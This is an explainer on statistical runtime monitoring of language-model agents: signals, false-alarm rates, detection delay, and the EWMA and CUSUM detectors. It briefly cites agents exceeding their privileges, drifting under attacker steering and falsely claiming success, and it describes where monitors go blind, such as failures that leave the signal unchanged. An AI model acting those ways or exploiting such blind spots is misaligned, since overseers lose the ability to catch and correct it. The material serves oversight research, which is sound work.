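# Runtime monitoring of long-running language-model agents: sampling windows, drift and detection delay

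## What a runtime monitor sees and when it raises an alarm

A runtime monitor is a program that measures a system while it runs and raises an alarm when the measurements suggest that something has gone wrong. Statisticians worked out much of the theory in the 1940s and 1950s, largely for factory quality control, where an inspector decides from a stream of sampled parts whether a machine has slipped out of adjustment. The same problem arises with language-model agents. These are programs in which a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next one.

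*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model sends it a prompt containing instructions and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model, such as listing the files in a folder. The program carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies with a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

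A *step* is one action and the observation that follows it. A *run* is one continuous piece of work from start to finish, which papers also call a "trajectory" or "episode". "Turn" is ambiguous because Bolin uses it for everything between the user's request and the final message, while other papers use it for a single step.

Anthropic found that in the longest-running sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months, and few users will read along for that long.

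### Four kinds of signal

A *signal* is any quantity that a monitor measures during the run. The kinds of signal differ mostly in the access they need.

Action records are the easiest to get, because the program that runs the agent's loop already logs which tools the agent called, whether the calls returned errors and how long they took. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, computed 31 counts, rates and yes-or-no indicators from the logs of web-browsing agents, including repeated actions, loops and execution errors, without any extra model queries. Logs are better at showing what an agent did than whether its content was right. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, ran a monitor built on step records over 604 runs from an outside safety benchmark. It flagged about half of the runs in which the agent exceeded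 its privileges, but under 4% of those in which the problem was inaccurate information.

A monitor can estimate token uncertainty from the probabilities a model assigns to every candidate as it writes each token (a word or part of a word). If the chosen token had probability *p*, its surprisal is −log *p*, and the average surprisal over a step is a rough measure of how unsure the model was. This only works if the company serving the model returns the probabilities, and Pan and colleagues could not get them for Claude. Instead, they asked the agent for its next move several times at the same point and measured how far the answers agreed. This method works with any model but requires extra queries.

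It is not clear how much a monitor gains from uncertainty. Dubey removed uncertainty from the monitor on four sets of runs, and the AUROC did not change. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked failing run gets a higher score than a randomly picked healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Across 2,183 runs with five models, Pan and colleagues found that logs and repeated queries matched or beat the strongest available uncertainty method in all 15 comparisons on one benchmark and in 9 of 15 on the other.

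A second model can also act as a judge by reading the record so far and scoring it. The judge needs access only to the log, but every check requires a model call, whereas Dubey's statistical monitor scores a step in about 200 microseconds. Judges are also less reliable than designers sometimes assume. In Dubey's test on 161 prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 54.8% of the failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the healthy cases. It caught every case in which the agent had wandered from its goal, but only 18% of those in which something had corrupted the agent's context. This was one small test of a model that Google has since superseded, and a newer judge may well do better.

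Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute to produce each token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from them, such as whether the run will fail. Using a probe requires either the model's weights or a serving system that passes on activations, and outside customers of a commercial model usually have neither. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained probes on three small open models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) in a crafting game and a simulated web shop, with 800 runs for each pairing of model and environment and at most 20 steps per run. The probes were generally informative from the first step, though with one model in the web shop only after the second. A scorer built from token probabilities, lengths and error counts was barely better than chance at the first step and became useful around the third or fourth.

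Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks, with no information about how the current run is going. In their example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt the failure rate of its task reaches an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 runs, but exactly 0.500 within either task. When they compared failed runs only with successful runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and early probes on activations were also weak. Ruan and colleagues tested their probes only on tasks outside the training set, but a probe can learn what hard tasks look like in general, so it is unclear how much of their early signal is about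 the run.

### From signal to alarm

At each step the monitor computes one number from the present and past signals, the *monitor statistic*, and compares it with a fixed *threshold*. The *alarm* is the first moment at which the statistic crosses the threshold. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts this in the standard notation of change detection:

τ = min { t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b }

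Here Z_t is the signal at step t, W_t is the monitor statistic, b is the threshold and τ is the time of the alarm. Dubey uses only healthy runs to set the threshold, choosing b so that the highest value of W_t exceeds it in only a small share of those runs, say 5%.

The other terms are easier to explain with an invented example. A coding agent makes 400 tool calls, one per step. While it is healthy, 10% of its calls fail, for example because a file is missing or a test does not compile. After step 200, the agent misunderstands how the code fits together, and 30% of its calls fail. At step 400, it hands in a program that does not work. The calls are independent, meaning that at a given failure rate, the outcome of one call does not affect the next. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, but real agents break it because they often retry a call that failed.

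The *onset* is when the process leading to failure begins, here directly after step 200. If the alarm comes at step 230, the *detection delay* from onset to alarm is 30 steps, and the *lead time* from alarm to failure is 170 steps. An alarm at step 90 would be a *false alarm*, and so would any alarm in a run that stays healthy to the end. The average run length, which is the mean number of healthy steps before a false alarm, is the usual measure of how rare false alarms are.

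The *failure* is the broken program at step 400. The failed calls are only a signal, and they may rise because of harmless drift, such as when the agent reaches a harder part of the job. Judging failure therefore requires a standard outside the signal, such as a set of tests that the agent cannot see. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which measuring success by the stability of a model's output would have shown an improvement while accuracy fell. Over 30 dialogues of 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while its stability score rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

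Papers define the onset of failure differently, which changes what their numbers mean. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies single responses, not agents, in which a model falls into endless repetition. It places the onset at the first token of the first loop, where the failure itself starts, so it counts an earlier alarm as a useful warning rather than a false alarm. With thresholds that allowed alarms on 5% of healthy responses, the probes typically raised the first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the loop in two of the three models, and after it had begun in the third. Pan and colleagues instead place the onset at the first critical error that the agent never corrects. They used a language model to find that step and compared its choice with human labels on 150 runs; the two were within one step of each other 80% of the time. With labels that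 rough, a one-step difference in detection delay between two monitors means little.

### Only the past counts

In the formula above, the statistic at step t depends only on signals up to step t. Evaluations can easily break this requirement. A test that scores a monitor "halfway through the run" uses the run's final length, which is unknown while the agent is still working. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore place their checkpoints after a fixed number of turns. De Negri and colleagues built a rule that illustrates the problem by flagging the last token of any response that hits the length limit. The rule earns an almost perfect AUROC because every repeating response hits that limit and few others do, but it cannot give early warning because it fires only when the response ends.

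Researchers can legitimately use later steps to label a run, although the monitor can't use them when it decides whether to raise an alarm. For example, researchers can only tell whether an error at step 210 went uncorrected by looking at the steps that followed, and they need such labels to train the monitor and score it.

Testing before deployment shows only whether the system behaved acceptably in the situations its testers tried. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why that result may not hold over a long run. The same starting point can lead to different runs, failures often arise from the way planner, memory and tools work together, and the outside services and data that an agent relies on keep changing. Behaviour can also shift as memory builds up. The review classed only 14 of its 262 papers as mainly about validity over time, though one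 person did the screening and the count measures the amount of published research, not its quality.

Diagnosis, unlike monitoring, starts with a finished run and a known outcome. It is still hard. Dubey cites earlier work in which automatic methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%. But diagnosis can show what evidence a monitor might have had. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. We should not expect a monitor to reach 72%, since evidence is much easier to recognise once the outcome is known, but the figure suggests that many failures leave traces early enough for a monitor to detect them.

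### One failed call, or fifty

Suppose a monitor in the 400-step example checks only whether each call fails. A failed call is three times as likely after the onset as before it (30% against 10%), so each failure triples the odds that the onset has already happened. One failure therefore raises a 1% chance to only about 3%. A monitor that raised an alarm at every failed call would produce around 20 false alarms in the first 200 steps.

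Counting over several calls separates the two conditions better. The table gives the chance of an alarm for four rules, each applied once to a fresh block of calls.

| Calls in the block | Alarm if at least this many fail | Chance of alarm, healthy (10% fail) | Chance of alarm, after onset (30% fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 76% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% | 96% |

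With 50 calls, the monitor is right nearly every time if it checks only once, though repeated checks give it more chances to be wrong. But 50 calls are a quarter of the work left after the onset. By then the agent has made about 15 failed calls and 35 successful ones, and the successful ones may have done more damage because they changed the code based on a mistaken idea.

Many real runs would not last that long. In AFTraj-2K, a public collection of agent runs to which Dubey applied the same monitor, 61% of the 771 failed runs ended within three steps of the onset, and only 6.9% continued for nine steps or more. The monitor caught about half of the failures in runs that continued for at least nine steps after the onset, and none in runs that ended within three.

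Whoever designs a monitor therefore has three things to settle:

- What to remember. The statistic can cover the last ten calls or the last fifty, or it can be a running total such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up evidence from step to step.
- What to compare it with. The example simply states that 10% of calls fail in a healthy run. In practice someone has to estimate that figure, from earlier runs or from the opening stretch of the present one.
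- How much evidence to demand before raising an alarm. For a given statistic, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait after the onset.

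## False alarms and detection delay

The number of false alarms depends on how often a monitor checks. In the 400-step example, a monitor that raises an alarm when a block of 50 calls has ten or more failures does so in 2.5% of healthy blocks. A healthy run contains eight such blocks, so about 18% of healthy runs have at least one false alarm. Papers use "false-alarm rate" for both percentages and for other quantities.

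Lowering the false-alarm risk at each check makes small changes harder to detect. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* calculates this effect for a monitor that averages the correctness of a model's last 20 answers, starting from 80% accuracy. With a single check and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the monitor detects a drop of 24 percentage points four times out of five. Spreading the same 5% over 67 checks raises the drop it can detect at that rate to 38 points.

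### Measures of false alarms

Five quantities need separate names:

- The *per-step rate* is the chance of an alarm at a single healthy step.
- The *average run length* (ARL), already defined, is 1 divided by the per-step rate if the steps are independent and all have the same rate.
- The *per-run rate* is the share of healthy runs in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. It rises with the length of the run.
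- The *probability of an alarm before onset* applies to runs that do go wrong, and counts only the steps up to the onset.
- The *false share* is the proportion of all alarms that are false. It depends on how many runs fail, which the other four do not.

*A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) calculates how often a standard control chart would raise a false alarm in a factory. The chart does so on 0.27% of samples, so its average run length (ARL) is 1/0.0027, or about 370 samples. At 30 samples an hour, that is one false alarm every 12.3 hours of production on average. The calculation assumes independent samples, but the factory's readings were correlated, and the standard chart would have stopped the line far more often than the factory's own rules did.

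A monitor that carries evidence over from one step to the next doesn't have independent chances of a false alarm either. However, Pollak and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, proved that for a broad class of detectors, including CUSUM, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution when the ARL is large. This means that the risk in the next step stays about the same however long the run has been healthy. An exponential distribution is fixed by its mean alone, so the ARL then describes the whole false-alarm risk, as *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the First Exit Time of the Shiryaev-Roberts Diffusion* (2017) explains. The conversion is:

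P(false alarm within n healthy steps) ≈ 1 − e^(−n/ARL)

The ARL doesn't have to be very large for the waiting times to come close to the predicted shape. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) simulated four detectors ten million times each with an ARL of about 200 and found a close match.

With an ARL of 1,000, about 33% of healthy 400-step runs would have a false alarm, because the probability of having none is e^(−0.4), or 0.67. The mean is misleading because a few very long waits pull it up. In *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), a chart with an ARL of 500 has a median run length of only 348.

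Turning the formula round gives the ARL needed for a chosen per-run rate r:

ARL ≈ n / (−ln(1 − r))

For a 400-step run, a false-alarm rate of 5% per run requires an average run length (ARL) of about 7,800 steps, and a rate of 1% requires about 39,800. If the onset comes after step 200, the chance of a false alarm before it is roughly half the per-run rate, or 2.5% with an ARL of 7,800.

### Where the conversion breaks down

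*Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that if the chance of an alarm at each healthy step is at most α, the ARL is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, even if the steps are dependent. A per-step rate of 0.1% therefore guarantees an ARL of only about 500, compared with 1,000 if the steps are independent. The chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m × α, which is 40% for 400 steps at this rate.

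A monitor can also meet an ARL guarantee while raising many of its false alarms at the start of runs. Suppose a monitor tosses a coin at the first step, raises an alarm on heads, and otherwise raises one after 2,000 steps. Its ARL is about 1,000, yet half of all healthy 400-step runs have a false alarm. In *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, Ramdas (2026) gives a subtler example where the data contain almost no usable evidence, yet a detector can meet any ARL target with a worst-case delay of at most two steps. He therefore also requires that the chance of a false alarm by step n never exceed n/ARL.

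Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, build detectors that meet this requirement. With these, an ARL setting of 8,000 guarantees at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 400 steps, and this setting is only slightly higher than the approximate figure of 7,800. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes another safeguard, which limits the chance of a false alarm in any block of m successive steps.

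The conversion can also fail on real data because healthy behaviour changes too. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a detector to patients recovering from heart attacks. At a threshold with an ARL of about 1,203 measurements, the formula predicts that 5% of stable patients will have an alarm within 60 measurements. The detector raised one for 23% of the patients who survived. Their potassium levels had also shifted, though less than those of the patients who died. Harmless drift in an agent's signals could likewise cause more false alarms than the formula predicts.

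The length of a run may be unknown in advance. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) points out that independent tests with a constant per-step false alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1, however large the ARL. Limiting the probability of a false alarm over an endless run is therefore much stricter than requiring a large ARL, and implies an infinite ARL. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, meet this limit by raising the threshold with the logarithm of the step number. Their method doesn't require the run's length in advance, but it detects changes more slowly when they start late in the run.

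### Measures of delay

The delay depends on when the onset comes and what happened before it. A monitor may be close to its threshold after some harmless failures, or far below it after a long series of successful calls. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that once the ARL is fixed, no single detector has the smallest average delay for every onset. Researchers therefore have to choose how to summarize the delay. Below, ν is the last healthy step and τ is again the step of the alarm.

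Lorden's worst-case delay, from 1971, takes the average delay after the most unfavourable history and then the most unfavourable onset:

max over ν and over all histories x_1, …, x_ν of E[(τ − ν)⁺ | x_1, …, x_ν]

The plus sign means that an alarm before the onset counts as a delay of zero. Pollak's conditional delay, from 1985, averages over all histories that did not lead to a false alarm, and only then takes the most unfavourable onset:

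max over ν of E[τ − ν | τ > ν]

*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) states that Pollak's delay is never higher than Lorden's. Not all papers take the maximum over onsets. Saha and Ramdas, for instance, report the conditional average delay for one fixed onset, so their delays aren't directly comparable with Pollak's.

Under both definitions, the monitor can run until it raises an alarm, but an agent's run may end first. Leaving these missed onsets out of the average delay can make a poor monitor look fast. For example, a monitor might catch half of all onsets after 30 steps and miss the other half, which each occur 200 steps before the run ends. Its average delay is 30 steps if only the caught onsets count, and 115 if each miss counts as 200 steps. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, reports both averages for detectors of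 false statements in generated text. They are 11 to 13 tokens for the caught onsets and 56 to 66 with the misses included.

Huang and Veeravalli use *latency*, a limit that the delay exceeds in at most a chosen share of cases. A latency of 60 steps at the 20% level means that at least 80% of onsets lead to an alarm within 60 steps. This measure suits a designer who knows how long the agent can safely continue after something goes wrong.

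### The lower bound on delay

A monitor can't have both an arbitrarily large ARL and an arbitrarily short delay. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, state the classical result for Pollak's delay, and it also covers Lorden's, which is at least as large:

delay ≥ (ln(ARL) / D) × (1 + o(1))

The term o(1) stands for a correction that shrinks to zero as the ARL grows without limit. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one step provides on average after the onset. If p₀ is the distribution of the signal in a healthy run and p₁ its distribution after the onset,

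D = Σ p₁(x) ln(p₁(x) / p₀(x))

where the sum runs over all possible values x of the signal. In the 400-step example there are only two. A failed call triples the odds of an onset, so it counts for ln 3 = 1.10 units of evidence. These units are called nats when the logarithm is natural. A successful call is slightly less likely after the onset (70% against 90%), so it counts for ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 nats. After the onset, the average is

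D = 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.154 nats per step.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.116, so their order matters. The bound uses the average over the steps after the onset because the monitor has to detect the change from those steps.

The numerator, ln(ARL), is roughly the evidence that must accumulate before the monitor raises an alarm. Dividing it by 0.154 gives 45, 58 and 69 steps for the three ARLs.

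| ARL | Healthy 400-step runs with a false alarm | ln(ARL) / D | Calculated average delay of a CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 45 steps | about 25 steps |
| 7,800 | 5% | 58 steps | about 38 steps |
| 39,800 | 1% | 69 steps | about 49 steps |

The last column gives the delay, calculated exactly, for a CUSUM that starts from zero, adds 4 for each failed call and subtracts 1 for each successful one. These weights are close to ideal. This CUSUM detects the onset about 20 steps sooner than the simple quotient suggests, so the quotient is not a strict bound at these ARLs. The theorem is exact only in the limit, and with so little evidence per step the correction is still large here. Huang and Veeravalli cite a 1986 proof by Moustakides that a CUSUM with the ideal weights has the smallest possible worst-case delay, so a better detector could improve on the figures in the last column only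 slightly. The quotient is more reliable for differences between rows, because both columns rise by 13 or 14 steps from the first row to the second and by about 11 from the second to the third.

Huang and Veeravalli derive a related bound for runs of limited length. It grows with ln(T) + ln(1/r), where T is the length of the run and r is the permitted chance of a false alarm. For 400 steps and a 5% chance, the sum is ln(8,000), almost the same as ln(7,800). But their threshold rises during the run and, with a suitable choice of its free constant, reaches about 11.5 nats at step 275, whereas a fixed threshold of 9.0 nats is enough to guarantee an ARL of 7,800. The difference adds about 16 steps to the delay.

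### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the healthy distribution is known. If it is only known to lie in some range, *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* shows that the relevant D is the smallest divergence of the faulty distribution from any distribution in that range. If the designer knows only that a healthy agent's calls fail at most 15% of the time, D is the divergence between 30% and 15%, which is 0.072 nats. This is less than half of 0.154, so the quotient for an ARL of 7,800 rises from 58 to 124 steps. Knowing normal behaviour more precisely can therefore shorten the delay more than modestly relaxing the false-alarm limit.

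It also assumes that the steps are independent once we know whether the onset has happened. Xie argues that this is hard to justify for language models, because each prompt may depend on everything that came before. In an extreme case, if an agent made every call twice and got the same result both times, half of the steps would add no evidence, and the quotient for an ARL of 7,800 would double to about 117 steps. A monitor that ignored the repetition would also raise more false alarms than planned, because it would count each unlucky failure twice.

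The example also assumes that the change is sudden and lasting. If the failure rate rose gradually from 10% to 30% over 100 steps, the early steps would provide almost no evidence of the change. If the agent goes wrong without changing the signal, D is zero and waiting longer does not help. Dubey gives the case of a wrong but plausible number in a tool's output, which a monitor cannot detect from the records of the agent's steps without an outside reference.

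### Why the delay grows slowly, and when it is still too long

The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the data are if an onset has occurred than if the agent is still healthy. When steps are independent, their ratios multiply. After an onset, each step in a typical run raises the combined ratio by a factor of about e^0.154, or 1.17. In a healthy run, the chance that the ratio counted from a given step ever reaches a threshold A is at most 1/A. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays detection by only about 15 steps (ln(10)/0.154).

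If the agent worked for 4,000 steps instead of 400, keeping the per-run false-alarm rate at 5% would require ten times the ARL, which would again add only 15 steps to the detection delay.

The CUSUM is usually too slow for short runs. A ten-step run needs an ARL of only about 195 for a 5% per-run false-alarm rate, a fortieth of the ARL needed for 400 steps. But the average detection delay falls only from 38 steps to about 15, so most ten-step runs would end before the alarm.

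A stronger signal shortens the detection delay but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose that every call fails after the onset, and the monitor raises an alarm only after several failures in a row. Requiring three failures gives an ARL of about 1,100 for a healthy agent, and requiring four gives about 11,100. To keep false alarms below 5% of 400-step runs, the monitor has to wait for the fourth failure. Most of the failed runs in AFTraj-2K had ended by then.

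The exception is an event that never happens in a healthy run. Its p₀ is zero, so D is infinite and one occurrence is enough to raise an alarm. Dubey tested one such check, for whether a tool's result has one of the forms that the tool can return. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It flagged 218 failing runs, 215 of them within one step of the onset. But it caught only two kinds of injected failure, flagging 46% of the cases in which the researcher had corrupted the agent's context and 44% of those with looping.

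### How many alarms are true

A low per-run rate can still produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 1 run in 200 fails, and that the monitor detects 80% of the failing runs and raises a false alarm in 5% of the healthy ones. Out of 10,000 runs:

- 50 fail, and the monitor catches 40 of them.
- 9,950 are healthy, and the monitor flags about 498 of them.

Only 40 of the 538 alarms, or 7.4%, are true. A run that triggers an alarm is still about fifteen times as likely to be failing as a run picked at random, since only 0.5% of all runs are failing. Checking every alarm means about twelve wasted checks for each useful one, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the money and time each check takes.

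The same detector can therefore look good in a test with many failures and poor in ordinary use. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies runs in which an agent claims success without having done the task. When its detector flagged the top 10% of completed runs, it found 72% of these false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. Those figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes and that the detector flagged about 5% of the others. If only 1 run in 200 were a false success, and the detector flagged false successes and other runs at the same rates as before, about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

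Raising the threshold can increase the share of alarms that are true. In the calculation above, half of the alarms would be true if the per-run false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and detection stayed at 80%. This requires an ARL of about 100,000, which adds about 17 steps to the delay at 5%. That extra delay may be acceptable in a run with 200 steps left after the onset. Confirming that the false-alarm rate is actually 0.4% is harder than raising the threshold.

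### How many healthy runs it takes to verify a rate

If the true per-run rate is r, the chance of seeing no alarm in n independent healthy runs is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Supporting a claim that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes 59 healthy runs without an alarm. For 1%, it takes 299, and for 0.4%, about 750. If one of the runs raises a false alarm, supporting the 5% claim then takes 93 runs.

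Many published tests are smaller than this. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* applies the formula to its own data and finds that two stationary streams without an alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to 78%, and twelve with a rate of up to 22%. Dubey's checks on an agent's reported totals produced no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, but he had written them after inspecting failures from the same set of runs. He then froze the checks and found no false alarms in 64 new healthy runs, which puts the upper bound at 4.6%. For his check on the form of tool results, 1,825 healthy runs give an upper bound of 0.16%, although this is an average over the mix of agents and tasks he collected.

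A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of healthy runs may not do so on the next. Dubey usually aimed for 5%, but in the comparison with the checks his statistical monitor flagged 11 of the 63 healthy runs, or 17%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of flagging that many would be less than 1 in 1,000. When he set the threshold with one model and used it on another, the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. A measured false-alarm rate is therefore valid only for the agent, tools and settings used in the test.

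Healthy runs reserved for a final test cannot be used for training. *Learn then Bet* (2026) addresses this with a monitor for agents that learns its rules and sets its threshold on the same runs. The paper proves bounds on the probabilities of false alarms and missed detections for a finite number of runs. An error budget controls the trade-off between the two types of error.

### Several signals and many agents

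Monitoring more signals makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent signals each have a 5% false-alarm rate per run, 40% of healthy runs will have at least one false alarm. Giving each signal a rate of 0.5% keeps the total below 5%, even if the signals are correlated. Each signal then needs ten times the ARL, which adds 15 steps to the detection delay in the example when only one signal responds to the failure.

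When several signals respond together, combining them shortens the detection delay. Two independent signals that each provide 0.154 nats per step provide 0.307 together, which halves the quotient. But averaging them can hide a strong change in one signal when the others haven't moved. Dubey's monitor keeps a separate running total for each group of signals and compares the highest total with the threshold. The threshold comes from the highest totals in healthy runs, so it already accounts for the number of groups and any correlation between them.

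The number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of runs. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, a thousand healthy 400-step runs produce about 50 false alarms. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains, setting an average run length (ARL) for each stream separately controls the average number of false alarms across all streams in a given time, but an operator may care more about the share of alarms that are false. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines measures for both the number and the share, including the expected time until a chosen number of false alarms.

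Maintaining a low share of false alarms at all times requires thresholds that rise as monitoring goes on, so a failure that starts late can take very long to detect. The review of multi-stream detection describes a compromise called "error over patience", which relates the permitted error to how long monitoring has lasted.

When one cause, such as a faulty update to a shared tool, affects many agents at once, a monitor can pool their evidence. In the calculation with 20 answers and a single check, pooling six conversations reduces the smallest detectable drop in accuracy from 24 points to 10. Pooling doesn't help when only one agent has gone wrong, because the healthy ones dilute its signal.

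## Ways of accumulating evidence over time

When only one agent has gone wrong, a monitor's evidence has to come from that agent's own steps. Detectors differ in how much they keep from earlier steps and in what the designer has to know beforehand about healthy and failing runs.

### A threshold on a single step

The simplest monitor has no memory. It compares the present signal with the threshold:

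W_t = Z_t

A monitor can raise an alarm whenever a single reading exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the designer only needs to know how often a healthy signal exceeds it. This method works best when a failure causes one large jump. Suppose that the time a call takes follows a normal distribution while the agent is healthy. With the threshold three standard deviations above the mean, a false alarm occurs every 741 steps on average. If a failure raises the mean by three standard deviations, detection takes 2 steps on average. If it raises the mean by only one, detection takes 44 steps on average, whereas a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart with the same average time between false alarms needs about 10.

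A single-step threshold is useless for the failed calls in the 400-step example. The signal has only two values, so the only threshold available raises an alarm at every failed call, which gives an ARL of 10 steps.

A better score can sometimes remove the need to combine evidence across steps. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested nine single-step measures on runs in which an attacker had steered an agent away from its task while it kept using ordinary tools. They computed each measure with three models, and the best of the 27 combinations had an AUROC of 0.73. They then had a language model score each run on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the user's goal and relied on proper evidence. Using only the worst step of each run, these scores gave an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The model scored finished runs, so the study did not test early warning.

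### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) lets old observations fade gradually:

W_t = (1 − λ) W_{t−1} + λ Z_t

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest observation. With λ = 0.1, an observation makes up 10% of the average when it arrives and 3.5% ten steps later. With λ = 1, the average equals the newest observation, so the method is the same as the single-step threshold.

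In the 400-step example, the average stays near 10% before the onset and then moves towards 30%. With λ = 0.1 it covers half that distance in 7 steps, but its standard deviation in a healthy run is 6.9 percentage points. With λ = 0.05 the standard deviation falls to 4.8 points, but covering half the distance takes 14 steps. A small λ is therefore better for detecting small, lasting changes, and a large λ is better for big ones. The designer needs to know the mean and spread of the healthy signal but not its full distribution. These standard deviations assume that steps are independent. If failed calls cluster, the healthy average fluctuates more.

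The monitor that He and colleagues built keeps a decaying sum, s_t = γ s_{t−1} + u_t, where u_t measures how far a step departs from the user's task. With γ = 1 − λ, this is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) with smoothing weight λ, multiplied by a constant. Their test runs averaged only 7.9 steps, so the sum had little time to build up.

An EWMA can also serve as a moving baseline, which changes what it detects. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, does this in a method called Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM). It combines about 15 measurements into five scores, such as efficiency and safety, and averages each score over time:

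θ_t = λ S_t + (1 − λ) θ_{t−1}

The monitor raises an alarm when the score S_t is too far from its running average θ_t. This favours sudden changes, because the average soon catches up with a lasting one. At Shukla's default of λ = 0.25, the gap after a lasting jump is 75% of the jump at the first step and 24% at the fifth. If the score rises slowly and steadily, the gap never exceeds the amount it rises in three steps. Shukla nevertheless says this part of the method responds well to gradual drift.

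AMDM also checks whether the five scores form an unusual combination, using the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a set of values lies from the healthy average, allowing for how the values normally vary together. Shukla tested the method on simulated workflows in which agents started to deviate from their specification, with ten repetitions:

| Method | Average delay | False-positive rate |
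|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| EWMA alone | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| AMDM | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

These results are weak evidence. In the table, AMDM detects anomalies 4.2 seconds sooner than the EWMA alone and 6.7 seconds sooner than fixed thresholds, but in the text the gains across all types of anomaly are only 1.6 to 3.3 seconds and 2.3 to 3.9 seconds, respectively. Shukla also wrote the simulation and so chose the size of the injected changes.

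### CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum in 1954. It adds up the evidence that each step provides and never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln(p₁(Z_t) / p₀(Z_t)))

As before, p₀ is the healthy distribution of the signal and p₁ is its distribution after the onset. Without the limit at zero, a long healthy period would delay detection of a later failure. In the 400-step example, 200 healthy calls would bring the total to about −23, and it would take about 150 calls at the higher failure rate to bring it back to zero. With the limit, S_t is the largest total evidence for a failure across all possible onsets so far.

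Suppose that failures are evenly spread, with one in every ten calls before the onset at step 200 and three in every ten after it. A failed call adds 1.10 to the total and a successful one subtracts 0.25. Before the onset, each failure raises the total to 1.10 and the next five successes return it to zero. After the onset, the total gains 1.55 every ten calls and reaches 7.75 at step 250. For an ARL of 7,800, the usual threshold is ln(7,800) = 8.96, which the total crosses at step 254, on the 17th failed call since the onset. With randomly timed failures, the average delay is about 55 steps.

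The threshold ln(ARL) is higher than necessary. It guarantees an ARL of at least 7,800, but the actual ARL in this example is about 100,000. Lowering the threshold to about 6.2 gives an ARL of roughly 7,800 and reduces the average delay to the 38 steps calculated earlier. Finding this lower threshold requires either a calculation with the correct distributions or a large number of healthy runs.

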